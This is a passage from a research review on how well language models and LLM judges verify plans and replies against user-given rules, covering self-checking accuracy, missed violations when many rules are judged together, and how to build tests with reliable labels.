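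### Better instructions and newer models

Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the same kind of loop with October 2024 versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro. On 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, the model solved 49.8% without checking and 89.3% when it checked its own plans by a majority vote of five verdicts. With feedback from VAL, a sound verifier, instead, it solved 91.5%, only slightly more.

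Much of the improvement came from the checking prompt. It told the model to take each action in turn, look up its preconditions, test them and write down the resulting state. Bohnet and colleagues removed parts of the prompt and measured the effect on 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks:

| Checking prompt | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No checking | about 56% |
| Reason through the plan, with no further instructions | 57.5% |
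| Verify every action, but with no procedure or action definitions | 64.0% |
| Follow the procedure for every action | 74.4% |
| Procedure and action definitions | 79.5% |
| Procedure, definitions, worked examples and a vote of five | 84.6% |

Self-checking barely helped when the prompt made only a general request to reason through the plan. The language of the problem also mattered. When Bohnet and colleagues tried Stechly and colleagues' checking prompts on Gemini with problems in English, self-checking raised the score from 18.5% to 19.2%, or from 20.3% to 29.7% when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning. With the step-by-step request and problems in PDDL, the standard formal language for planning problems, the score rose from 39.2% to 65.0%. Families write their rules in English, so they can probably expect a lower score than the 89.3%.

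The remaining mistakes were mostly approvals of broken plans, and Gemini rarely rejected a valid one. On the larger Blocksworld problems, Gemini solved 79.5% when it checked its own plans without voting and 92.7% with feedback from VAL. On Mystery Blocksworld, self-checking with voting did as well as VAL (37.8% against 37.3%, within the margin of error), so the main obstacle there had become writing the plan. On the smaller problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also improved, from 68% to 89.5%, as did GPT-4o, from 42.8% to 64.2%. The much smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve on Blocksworld.

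Reasoning models have since done better. In Ramani and colleagues' test, GPT-5 reached 99.6% accuracy with its reasoning effort set to low. Qwen3.5-27B scored lower in Huang and colleagues' test, at 93.1%, but the questions were open-ended and the model is much smaller. When Qwen had to write a program that enumerated the possible states, its score on the same validation questions fell to 55.4%. Across the benchmark's tasks, many of these programs encoded the problem incorrectly.

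Stronger models also make mistakes when they write checkers. *VerifierBench* (2026) includes a task in which a checker must confirm that an assistant changed a user's location and left the name and email address alone. Claude Opus 4.8's checker accepted 12 of 18 faulty cases because it didn't properly check the name and email. GPT-5.6-sol's checker rejected all six correct cases because it couldn't read the format of the user's profile. Kimi K3's checker accepted two faulty cases. A single task isn't enough to rank the models, but it shows that a model can overlook a requirement when it writes a checker, just as it can when it gives the verdict itself.

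### Household tasks and tool calls

Everyday plans rarely come with a complete list of preconditions. Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025), in *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, tested four models on TEACh, a dataset of household tasks that people carried out in a simulated home. The researchers labelled 1,408 actions by hand, and each model had to flag unnecessary or contradictory actions and point out missing ones. These are the results after one pass:

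| Verifier | Errors found | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 80% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 74% | 90% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 74% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 100% |
| Hand-written rules | 22% | 71% |

Letting a planner revise the plan and the judge check it again helped most of the models. The study's headline figures, "up to 90% recall and 100% precision", come from different judges. In one pairing, o4-mini found 90% of the errors, but a fifth of its flags were wrong. DeepSeek-R1 raised no false flags and missed about a third of the errors. Gemini 2.5 had the best balance, finding 89% of the errors with 99% of its flags correct.

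Many of these errors, such as picking up a remote control while cooking, waste effort but would not break any hard rule. The judges had trouble when a plan picked up an object early and used it much later, and Hariharan and colleagues suspect a weakness with long-range dependencies. That difficulty is more relevant here because, under R2, a meal creates a requirement that the verifier must remember until the next meal.

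*VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) translates a household task into linear temporal logic (LTL), then has a language model move, remove or add steps while looking at a few neighbouring steps at a time. Its results are harder to interpret because the evaluation compares the corrected plans with reference plans and doesn't measure detection of broken rules. With Claude as the verifier, ordering errors fell from 16.5 to 9.5 per plan, but missing actions fell only from 10.3 to 10.2. With Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, missing actions rose to 11.2. The best F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that were right, was 0.65.

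The ordering score compares the two plans position by position, so one harmless extra step at the beginning can make every later step count as an error. A different but equally good way of making tea would also score badly. Still, the result for missing actions is discouraging for a rule like R1 (children wear flotation devices before any swim), which the Venice plan breaks by leaving out a step.

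The formulas contributed little to VerifyLLM. Without them, ordering errors rose only from 9.5 to 9.8. This may be because the formulas don't enforce order. The one printed for "Heat water, add tea, serve", for example, requires each action to happen eventually but allows any order.

Hao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GNNVerifier*, studied plans made of tool calls. In one example, a plan sends a poster to the tool meant for a chart and the chart to the tool meant for the poster. Each step reads well by itself, but the connections between steps are wrong. Their verifier is a graph neural network, a model that processes the plan as a graph of steps and the links between them. They trained it on good plans that they had damaged by swapping tools and deleting steps.

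When GPT-4o reviewed and revised the plans without any other help, the share that exactly matched the reference fell in all twelve combinations of three planning methods and four datasets. On a dataset of everyday services, the simplest planner's share fell from 72.8% to 48.2%. With the graph verifier instead, it rose to 78.8%. A program that checked only whether the tools' inputs and outputs fitted together never lowered the score, but often left it unchanged.

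The test doesn't give a detection rate for GPT-4o, because it combines finding faults with fixing them and its exact matching again penalises good alternatives. It does show that a review can make a good plan worse.

### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in what counts as an error. Blocksworld has complete rules, so a program can decide whether a verdict is right. For kitchen tasks, people decide whether an action was necessary, and Hariharan and colleagues acknowledge that their labels involve subjective judgement. Hand-written rules did badly on TEACh because nobody can list every unnecessary action a person might take in a kitchen, but that isn't a reason to avoid using code to add up a holiday budget.

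The source of the errors probably matters too. A planted error usually damages an otherwise correct plan, which may leave an obvious gap. When a model writes the plan itself, it has already produced the errors as plausible text. None of these studies tested the same verifier on both kinds of error under otherwise equal conditions, so the size of the effect is unclear.

Who wrote the plan may also matter, because a model that misreads a precondition when it writes a plan might misread it again when it checks the plan. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro checked their own plans, while GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B judged plans from benchmarks. On TEACh, o4-mini as the judge found 88% of the errors when it was also the planner and between 85% and 90% when another model was. This is only weak evidence that models check their own plans as well as they check others', because people had written the original plans.

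### Which findings about GPT-4 still hold

The claim that language models cannot check Blocksworld plans is out of date. The broader claim that self-checking makes performance worse is also out of date, at least for formal puzzles with a careful prompt. The 2023 and 2024 results still fairly describe GPT-4 with the prompts those researchers used.

Adding a critic still doesn't reliably help in less favourable settings. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested assistants that act one step at a time, where a run fails as soon as the assistant attempts an action whose preconditions don't hold. Neither a critic nor a memory of past failures improved on a simple loop of reasoning and acting. Most unsuccessful runs ended on a failed precondition. The four models include Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which is neither large nor recent, so stronger models might do better.

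A sound verifier still has an advantage over self-checking, but a much smaller one. On Blocksworld, the advantage was 32 percentage points for GPT-4 and about two for Gemini 1.5 Pro with voting. GPT-5's error rate on simple plans is even lower, but it can't be used to infer how often GPT-5 would miss a violation of a rule that a parent has just made up, or of one rule among many.

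## Violations missed when many rules are checked together

A plan can break several rules at once, as the Venice plan does. Listing every violation is much harder than noticing that something is wrong. This matters because users will often fix the listed violations and assume the rest of the plan is fine.

### The chance of a complete list

Suppose a verifier catches each violation independently with probability r. If a plan breaks k rules, the verifier reports at least one violation with probability `1 − (1 − r)^k` and all of them with probability `r^k`. At a detection rate of 90%, it would report at least one of the Venice plan's three violations 99.9% of the time, but all three only 72.9% of the time.

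| Detection rate | Rules broken | At least one reported | All reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 99.2% | 51.2% |
| 90% | 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 90% | 3 | 99.9% | 72.9% |
| 90% | 10 | over 99.9% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 10 | over 99.9% | 90.4% |

Parents who fixed only the listed violations would therefore still have a broken plan more than a quarter of the time. They might also trust the plan more than before, since the verifier had just caught some real mistakes. Some participants in the U-Define study reported missed violations in plans that broke several rules. If a test scored only one verdict per plan, this verifier would still score as correct on the Venice plan 99.9% of the time.

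The assumption that misses are independent is convenient but probably false. A long, confusing plan might make a model miss several violations together, which would make complete lists of violations more common than if misses were independent. A model that stops checking after finding one violation would produce fewer complete lists. But if a model detects each of three violations 90% of the time, its chance of listing all three must be between 70%, if no two misses ever occur together, and 90%, if all three always do.

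Checking the plan a second time helps if the second check's misses are independent of the first's. Together, the two checks would then find all three violations 97% of the time. But a model that misunderstood R2 the first time may well misunderstand it again, and a second check would then add little.

### Detection can fall as violations accumulate

The formula also assumes that r stays the same however many violations there are. In *Self-Guided LLM Reasoning for Error Diagnosis in Vehicle Routing Problems*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted errors, from missing entries to broken capacity limits, in descriptions of delivery-routing problems and asked a language model to find them. The model found a smaller share of the errors when a problem contained more of them. These errors were in a planner's input, not in a finished plan, but if the same thing happens with plans, `r^k` is too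 high.

The detection rate also fell from 87.3% for problems with one type of constraint to 22.3% for problems with six. This is weaker evidence that the number of rules matters, because the six-constraint figure averages only two kinds of problem, and both include delivery time windows and distance limits. The model found none of the planted violations of those two constraints even in much simpler problems, so some of the decline comes from the added rules being harder to check.

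Zhang and colleagues also tried repairing the errors the model had found and asking it to look again. After several rounds, detection approached 100% on some problems with simple constraints but stayed well below that for time windows and combinations of constraints. Having the model write and run its own analysis program before answering was more effective, and it found over 98% of the errors in both kinds of six-constraint problem. Checking the Venice budget takes a much easier calculation of the same sort.

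Telling a model how many problems to look for can lead it to report the right number without identifying the right problems. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) compared proofreading prompts with and without the true number of errors. When given the number, GPT-5.4 improved its score for reporting the right count from 0.58 to 0.99, but its score for identifying the actual errors stayed at 0.20. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score for identifying them rose from 0.28 to 0.51, so the hint can help.

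### The same rule judged alone and among 56 others

A model may judge a rule differently when it sees other rules beside it, so the number of rules can matter even when a plan breaks only one. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* with six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. The models judged chatbot replies, not plans, in 500 scenarios. The 57 rules were simplified from the specification OpenAI publishes for its models' behaviour, and ranged from "Be warm" to "Do not encourage self-harm".

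Each model judged each reply in two ways. For a whole-ruleset judgement, it saw all 57 rules, gave a verdict on each, and then decided whether the reply broke any of them. For separate-call judgements, it saw one rule at a time. Liao and colleagues repeated every call five times and averaged the results, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

They coded "violated" as 1, "unsure" as ½ and "not violated" as 0. If Y_C(s) is the whole-ruleset judgement of scenario s, and Y_ci(s) is the separate-call judgement on rule i, the model is inconsistent when:

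`Y_C(s) ≠ max Y_ci(s)`

The maximum is 1 if the model flags at least one rule as broken when checking each rule separately. For example, a model would be inconsistent about the Venice plan if it flagged R2 when checking that rule alone but reported no violation when checking R1, R2 and R3 together.

The models were inconsistent in roughly 10–30% of scenarios with two randomly chosen rules and in 40–80% with all 57. Every model became more inconsistent as the ruleset grew, but MCJudgeBench, another test of LLM judges, found that instability does not rise steadily with the number of constraints.

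Liao and colleagues also compared the verdicts on each rule. Depending on the model, 37 to 45 of the 57 rules (64.9–78.9%) had a significantly different violation rate in the two settings. In almost every case, the model found fewer violations when given the full ruleset. Many of the largest changes were in rules about style, such as "Be concise and conversational", but the models also found fewer violations of "Try to prevent imminent real-world harm", one of the rules OpenAI ranks highest.

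In one scenario, an exhausted parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. The chatbot replies that it is generally considered safe, gives a typical dose, and says it would probably try it for a few weeks in the parent's place. One rule is to provide information "without giving regulated advice". When asked about that rule alone, Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that the reply broke it because it gave dosing figures and a personal recommendation for a child's medication. When given all 57 rules, the model considered the same problem and identified that the reply didn't suggest asking a paediatrician, but found no major violations.

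Other violations got much less attention. One chatbot told a passenger who felt "a bit buzzed" to take over driving from her drunker husband. When GPT-OSS-120B was given only the rule against encouraging illicit behaviour, it reasoned at length that the passenger might also be over the limit, and flagged the reply. With the full ruleset, it dismissed the rule in two short sentences, saying that the reply encouraged safe behaviour.

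### Are the separate verdicts right?

An inconsistency between separate and combined verdicts doesn't always mean that the model missed a violation. Liao and colleagues had no correct answers to compare the verdicts with, and some of the separate verdicts look too strict. In one scenario, a user who feels unreal asks for proof that they are a living human. The chatbot suggests several physical tests, including gently touching the back of the throat to trigger the gag reflex, and recommends a doctor or therapist if the feeling persists. When Gemma-4-31B was given only the rule about preventing imminent harm, its reasoning switched between verdicts before it concluded that the reply broke the rule. When given all the rules, it found no violation, and many people would agree.

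There can also be good reasons to read a rule in light of the others. Courts read statutes this way, and Liao and colleagues cite the established legal principles that a text should be read as a whole and that its provisions should be read as compatible where possible. A long reply may break "Be concise and conversational" if that is the only rule, but be acceptable if "Be thorough but efficient" also applies. This could explain many of the changes in judgments on style rules.

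This explanation is less convincing for the most important rules. In a second test, Liao and colleagues gave each rule its level of authority from OpenAI's original specification and counted missed violations only for the 20 rules at the top level. Every model was still inconsistent in at least 20% of scenarios, although this figure also includes cases where a model reported a violation when checking the whole ruleset but found none when checking each rule separately. Reading the Venice rules together would not excuse the violation of R1 either, because neither a €400 budget nor a medication schedule makes it acceptable for children to swim without flotation devices.

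Taking the maximum also creates a statistical problem, because one false alarm in any of the separate calls makes the maximum 1. If each call had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, at least one would occur about 2% of the time with two calls and 44% of the time with 57. Inconsistency would therefore rise with the number of rules even if every whole-ruleset judgement were correct.

Liao and colleagues checked for this by counting a rule as broken only if at least three of five repeated calls flagged it. This would almost eliminate random false alarms. If each call had a 1% chance of randomly flagging each rule, the chance of any of the 57 rules being wrongly counted as broken would be about 0.06%. The inconsistency rates hardly changed, so random errors are not the main explanation. But this check can't remove a false alarm that the model repeats on every call, as it might with the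 gag-reflex test.

The comparison of individual rules is better evidence because it doesn't use a maximum. It compares a model's verdicts on one rule in the whole-ruleset calls with its separate-call verdicts on the same rule and the same 500 scenarios. False alarms that are equally common in both settings cancel out, including those that the model repeats every time. Nearly all the significant changes in violation rates were towards leniency. If the other rules made no difference, about as many rates would rise as fall. Within a single call, the overall judgement almost always matched the verdicts on the individual rules, so the shift happens while the model is judging each rule rather than when it combines the verdicts.

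This shows that the other rules change the verdict, but not which verdict is correct. The cause is also uncertain. The other rules may change how the model interprets the one in question, or the model may reason less about each rule when it has 57 to check. In a related test, Gemma-4-31B wrote about 1,600 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning for each judgement of the whole ruleset, or about 28 per rule.

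### Changing the prompt, the judge or the rules

One possible remedy is to make the model check the rules one by one. Liao and colleagues compared three prompts. The first asked only for an overall verdict, the second encouraged the model to consider every rule before answering, and the third required it to write down a verdict on each rule. The table shows how often the overall verdict was inconsistent with the verdicts from separate calls.

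| Model | Overall verdict only | Encouraged | Forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-32B | 75.1% | 72.4% | 65.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 72.0% | 66.3% | 72.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 62.8% | 51.2% | 47.2% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 44.2% | 38.2% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.6% | 41.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.6% | 58.4% | 61.5% |

Compared with asking only for an overall verdict, requiring a complete rule-by-rule list helped Olmo, GPT-OSS and Luna, made Muse-Glimmer and Claude Haiku worse, and made no difference to Gemma. Only encouraging the models to consider each rule was safer, since it made none of them worse. Without either instruction, Gemma usually examined only the rules that seemed most likely to be violated, while Olmo sometimes focused on one rule and left the rest unchecked. A complete list prevents a model from skipping rules, but it doesn't ensure that the model checks each one carefully.

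Liao and colleagues also trained Gemma to be more consistent. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers and learns to favour those that earn a higher reward. The reward was higher when the overall verdict matched the one implied by the original model's verdicts on each rule in separate calls. On new scenarios, the inconsistency rate fell from 0.709 to 0.375. The trained model changed 36.4% of its overall verdicts but only 3.7% of its verdicts on individual rules, so training had mostly moved the overall verdicts towards the individual ones.

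However, a model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. The same training made a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, much more consistent, but afterwards it reported a violation in almost every scenario. The training also treats the separate verdicts as the standard, so if those are too strict, the model learns to be too strict. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that training could equally make the separate verdicts match the whole-ruleset ones.

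Their third approach was to rewrite the rules without changing the judge. RuleForge, the system they built for this, uses two AI agents with opposing goals. One looks for scenarios where the rules are ambiguous, and the other rewrites the rules to remove the ambiguity and is penalized for departing from their original intent. The system measures ambiguity much as He and colleagues did, by how far one model's verdicts differ under twelve methods of interpretation.

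Liao and colleagues ran RuleForge ten times and tested the two most promising rulesets on 500 new scenarios. The new rules turned 17.8% and 21.4% of the scenarios from inconsistent to consistent, and 4.0% from consistent to inconsistent. Both rulesets state which rules take priority in a conflict and make some rules more specific. For instance, one rule now requires the chatbot to refuse requests for personalised medical advice, which would leave less room for disagreement about the melatonin reply.

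Part of the improvement may come from how Liao and colleagues measured it. They always included the priority rules in the separate calls, so the judge had more of the same information in both settings. The two rewritten rulesets also set different priorities. One puts the safety and legal rules above everything else, while the other puts them second, after the user's explicit instructions. RuleForge penalized neither ruleset for changing the original intent. Liao and colleagues accepted both as valid readings of the original list, which had no priorities, but they say people should check any rewritten rules and the designers should choose the priorities.

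The Venice family could state their priorities simply, by saying that a relaxed pace never justifies skipping medication. They might also say what should happen if hiring flotation devices would take the day over €400. Without that instruction, a model that takes both rules into account may resolve the conflict itself and report no violation.

### One rule per call or all at once

Other studies have compared checking one criterion per call with checking the whole list at once in rubric judging, where a model marks a piece of writing against a list of criteria. Some of these studies have reference labels, so they can test which method is more accurate. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods using balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria that the text meets and on those it fails. When the judges explained their reasoning, GPT-4.1 scored 82.2%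 with one criterion per call and 70.4% with the whole list. Qwen2.5-32B scored 77.4% and 69.9%. Asking for an explanation improved both methods by 7 to 9 percentage points.

The true gap is probably smaller than this because of how Pan and colleagues built the test. Four models first judged each complete list, and the researchers discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. This removed many of the cases that whole-list judging handles well. The models then judged the remaining criteria again in a more focused way, and many of the reference labels came from verdicts on which they agreed. People who checked a sample of 160 labels agreed with 85% of them. That agreement is high enough to suggest that separate calls are more accurate, but too low to establish by how much.

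Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation*, found a smaller difference in accuracy. They compared the verdicts of four small and mid-sized models on medical conversations with those of GPT-4.1. Two models agreed with GPT-4.1 slightly more often when they judged one criterion at a time, and the other two when they judged the criteria together. This is only a rough test of accuracy, because GPT-4.1 also makes mistakes. Yu and colleagues also point out that related criteria may provide useful context.

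Their evidence that the method changes the verdicts is much stronger. When Qwen3-32B judged up to ten criteria per conversation, 88.7% of its individual verdicts were the same with either method, but all the verdicts matched in only 36% of conversations. The `r^k` formula gives a similar drop for eight or nine criteria if the changes are independent. Random variation can't explain the changes, because the models' answers matched at least 98% of the time when they repeated the same task.

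The gap between joint and separate scores widened as the number of criteria grew. When Qwen3-32B marked scientific answers from 0 to 4, the two sets of scores differed by an average of 0.20 points with two criteria and 0.36 with eight. Changing the order of the criteria or adding irrelevant ones also changed the verdicts. Unlike in Liao and colleagues' study, the changes didn't always make the judge more lenient. In one example, Qwen3-14B raised its score for one criterion and lowered its score for another in the same call.

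One possible cause is that the model's conclusion about one criterion affects what it writes about the next. In ten samples from Qwen3-14B, Yu and colleagues found that the model directed about 17% of its attention to its own analysis of the first criterion while writing about the second. Training the model to reason as it would about a single criterion reduced this to about 5% and made its verdicts more consistent. This resembles the halo effect in people, where a good impression in one respect improves ratings in others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, compared models with trained human markers using the same marking scheme and found no credible evidence of a larger halo effect in the models.

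### What separate calls cost

Separate calls can produce more false alarms. If each check had the PROBE judge's false alarm rate of about 73%, and errors were independent, checking three rules separately would flag about 98% of plans that obey all three. With a false alarm rate of 1%, it would flag about 3%. A system could reduce the problem by judging each rule alone and then showing the model any apparent violation again, along with the rules that might justify it. The second check could clear apparent violations that another rule permits, and the other rules could not cause the model to miss a violation in the first check.

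Checking each rule in a separate call also takes more money and time. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran three inexpensive LLM judges on the same 5,003 verdicts using both methods. Judging one criterion per call took 5,003 requests, while judging whole lists took 1,021 and used about a third as much input text. For a family with three rules, the extra cost is negligible, and a system can make the calls at the same time. But with 57 rules, judging each rule separately five times in all of Liao and colleagues' 500 scenarios takes 142,500 calls per model, compared with 2,500 when each call covers the whole ruleset.

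Rao and Callison-Burch mainly asked whether cheaper classifiers, which return probabilities without written reasoning, could replace LLM judges. They found that the classifiers often could, whichever way the LLM judges read the criteria. They also found that different judges tend to make the same mistakes. In the cases where one classifier was most confidently wrong, 96% of the LLM judges' verdicts matched its wrong answer, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. A second model may therefore miss many of the same violations as the first, even if it comes from a different company.

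## Measuring how often a verifier misses violations

To count missed violations, a person or program must establish which rules each plan actually breaks. Liao and colleagues did not have these correct answers.

### Building a test

Suppose a company wants to test the verifier that the Venice family uses. It collects several hundred plans and the rules users gave for each one, then labels each rule as obeyed or broken by the plan. It gives the verifier the plans and rules without the labels, and compares the verdicts with the labels. The company can then calculate the detection rate and the false alarm rate, which is the share of obeyed rules that the verifier reports as broken.

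The plans should come from the planner that people will use, because a weaker planner may make more obvious mistakes. The test also needs enough violations. If a planner obeys 90% of its rules, the company has to label about 1,000 rules to find 100 violations. Even then, it may find none of the kind it worries about most, such as children swimming without flotation devices.

### Where the correct answers come from

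People can label violations of any rule, including ones that no formula can decide, such as "nothing that would frighten a four-year-old". They are slow and make mistakes, but automatic labels can make the wrong verifier look best. *AtomCite* (2026) tests systems that check whether a cited page supports a claim. When scored against automatic labels, a checker that read only the extracted text did better than one that examined images of the pages. Two annotators then labelled cases independently and blind, and their labels showed that the text-only checker raised false alarms on nearly half of the supported claims. Many of those false alarms matched errors in the automatic labels, which had inflated its score.

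Another method is to take a plan that follows the rules and deliberately change it to violate one. The tester then already knows the right answer and can produce as many examples of a rare violation as the test needs. Su and colleagues instead kept the text and changed the instruction so that the text violated it. For a Venice plan that cost €350, this would mean lowering the budget to €300 rather than adding an expensive dinner.

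Planting violations also allows a comparison, because each faulty plan has a correct original. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, started with 193 correct runs of a simulated assistant that works with patient records. She made 416 faulty copies with one error each, such as a dose ten times too high or a missing laboratory check, and 60 copies with harmless edits. Six LLM judges then assessed the runs. Ghafouri's main measure is the share of faulty runs that a judge flags minus the share of their correct originals that it flags. When the judges saw only the assistant's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and about the same share of the faulty ones. They couldn't tell the two apart, though the detection rate alone would have suggested that they caught over half the errors.

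Simulation is the third source. LexiCon, the benchmark of puzzles with temporal rules, tests planners rather than verifiers, but its simulator produces the labels needed to test verifiers. Mantenoglou and colleagues first build the rules into the formal description of the puzzle. The simulator then follows the plan action by action, as VAL does, and a broken rule invalidates the plan just as a failed precondition would. The simulator also compares the plan's length with that of the shortest valid plan, found beforehand by a conventional planner.

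Converting text to formal actions is the weak point, because replacing a badly formatted step with the permitted action closest in spelling can change what the plan does. Suppose the permitted actions were `wear_vests` and `take_off_vests`, and a plan included the step `remove_vests`. It is five single-character edits from `wear_vests` and six from `take_off_vests`, so the simulator would put the children's vests on when the plan was to take them off, and could then label a dangerous plan as valid. A verifier that read the original plan and reported the violation would lose a point for a false alarm.

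How often this matters depends on the planner. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 almost always used the right format, and no more than 3% of their plans needed a replacement in any setting. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's figure reached 96% with ten rules on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 70–81% on household tasks but close to zero elsewhere. Most replacements may be harmless corrections of punctuation or spelling, but Mantenoglou and colleagues don't report how many changed a plan's meaning. A test could set the replaced plans aside for a person to read.

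Short checking programs can also give wrong labels. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) audits 30 of them. The most common problem, with 3,721 cases, was replies that obeyed a rule and then broke it in a note about having obeyed it. For example, a model avoids the letter "j" throughout its reply and then adds "I avoided the letter 'j'". The program is technically right to flag this, but few users would call it a failure. Ten of the 30 programs had no problems.

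### MCJudgeBench and the judge that always says yes

*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) used human labels to test LLM judges on one constraint at a time. The judges assessed replies to written instructions, not plans, but the task is similar. One instruction was to write two grammatical sentences without the letter "e". The reply had two grammatical sentences but included the words "near", "lone" and "tree", so it met two constraints and broke one.

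The benchmark has 141 instructions from two existing collections, with 653 constraints in total. A small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote the replies. Lee, Koh and colleagues chose it because stronger models tend to meet nearly every constraint, which would leave few violations to detect. Human annotators labelled 555 constraints as met ("yes"), 65 as broken ("no") and 33 as partly met ("partial"). Failures were most common in the longest instructions, where annotators labelled 24% of constraints "no" or "partial", compared with 8% in the easiest group.

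Three annotators independently labelled the same tenth of the instructions to measure agreement. Because most labels were "yes", annotators labelling at random in the same proportions would agree about 73% of the time. The researchers therefore used kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.88 for the three annotators together and between 0.81 and 0.93 for each pair. This is high, but a tenth of the benchmark should contain only about ten constraints labelled "no" or "partial", so it is weak evidence of how well people agree on violations.

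Each judge received the instruction, the reply and the full list of constraints, and had to label every constraint. Lee, Koh and colleagues report three kinds of measure:

- **Accuracy** is the share of the 653 constraints on which the judge's label matches the human one. They call it the constraint-level judge accuracy ratio.
- **Macro-F1** gives each of the three labels equal weight. For each label, precision P is the share of the judge's uses of it that are right, and recall R is the share of the true cases that the judge finds. The label's score is `F1 = 2PR / (P + R)`, and macro-F1 is the average of the three scores.
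- **Inconsistency** is how often the judge changes its label when the right answer stays the same. The researchers asked each judge the same question five times, and also tried rearranging the prompt and rewording the reply.

A judge that always answered "yes" without reading anything would miss every violation but still be right on 555 of 653 constraints, an accuracy of 85.0%. For "yes", its precision is 0.850 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.919. It never answers "no" or "partial", so its F1 is 0 for both, and its macro-F1 is `(0.919 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.306`.

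| Judge | Reasoning | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Labels that changed in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | – | 85.0% | 0.31 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | on | 85.8% | 0.60 | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | off | 85.5% | 0.52 | 7.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | on | 83.6% | 0.57 | 14.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | off | 85.3% | 0.53 | 24.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | off | 82.2% | 0.59 | 2.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | on | 84.8% | 0.60 | 14.1% |
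| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | off | 82.1% | 0.61 | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | on | 82.8% | 0.64 | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | off | 77.5% | 0.59 | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | on | 80.9% | 0.62 | 14.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | none | 77.0% | 0.44 | 35.4% |

The always-yes judge, which approves everything, is more accurate than eight of the eleven real configurations. The most accurate configuration, Gemini 3.1 Pro, labelled only about five more constraints correctly than the always-yes judge. GPT-5.2 without reasoning has one of the lowest accuracies in the table, but it is far more useful than the always-yes judge. The always-yes judge is also perfectly consistent, so a high consistency score doesn't show that a verifier works either.

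Every real judge scores higher than the always-yes judge on macro-F1, but macro-F1 doesn't measure missed violations. A third of the score depends on the 33 "partial" labels. A judge loses points for labelling a partly met constraint "no", even though a user with a hard rule would still get a warning. Labelling it "yes" is the more common error, and it leaves the user with no warning. Most of the judges labelled partly met constraints "yes" more often than "partial".

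The Venice plan's missing dose after lunch is a violation of this kind, because a lenient judge might decide that the plan mostly follows R2. *AtomCite* reports similar results on a different task. Its best verifier found every claim that the cited page did not support at all, and the only errors it missed were claims that the page partly supported.

Reasoning in writing before answering had mixed effects. It raised macro-F1 by 0.02 to 0.05 for all four models tested with and without it, but it lowered Flash-Lite's accuracy. When the models answered the same question five times, reasoning made three of them less stable and Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly more stable. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, changed its label on 2.9% of constraints without reasoning and 14.1% with it.

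These figures count a constraint if any of the five answers differs, so they would rise with more repetitions. Pairs of Haiku's answers with reasoning disagreed only 7.4% of the time. Rearranging the prompt changed 3% to 11% of labels, and rewording the reply changed 4% to 8%. These label changes were about as likely to correct a mistake as to introduce one.

### When violations are easier to detect than compliance

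By contrast, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, found that LLM judges were more likely to flag a compliant answer as a violation than to miss a real violation. SEQUOR tests whether assistants keep following rules through 50-turn conversations, and an LLM judge scores every reply. To choose that judge, the researchers paired 500 constraints with 500 tasks. For each pair, they had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash write one answer that followed the constraint and one that deliberately broke it. The four candidate judges recognised 98.1–98.8% of the violations but only 84.9–91.1% of the compliant answers.

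One reason may be that some of the answers meant to comply broke the rule. A model asked to write without pronouns may use one by mistake, whereas a model asked to break that rule will almost certainly succeed. Canaverde and colleagues checked only a subset of the answers by hand, so some of the apparent false alarms may have been real violations.

The choice of constraints also made the task easier. The researchers kept only constraints on which three LLM judges usually agreed, and all three were among the four candidates. They also removed constraints that models tend to follow without being told. This left rules such as "All responses must be snarky", which an ordinary answer breaks throughout. By contrast, *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on feedback about high-school students' programs. The judges accepted over 96% of the valid outputs but recognised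 fewer than 25% of the invalid ones.

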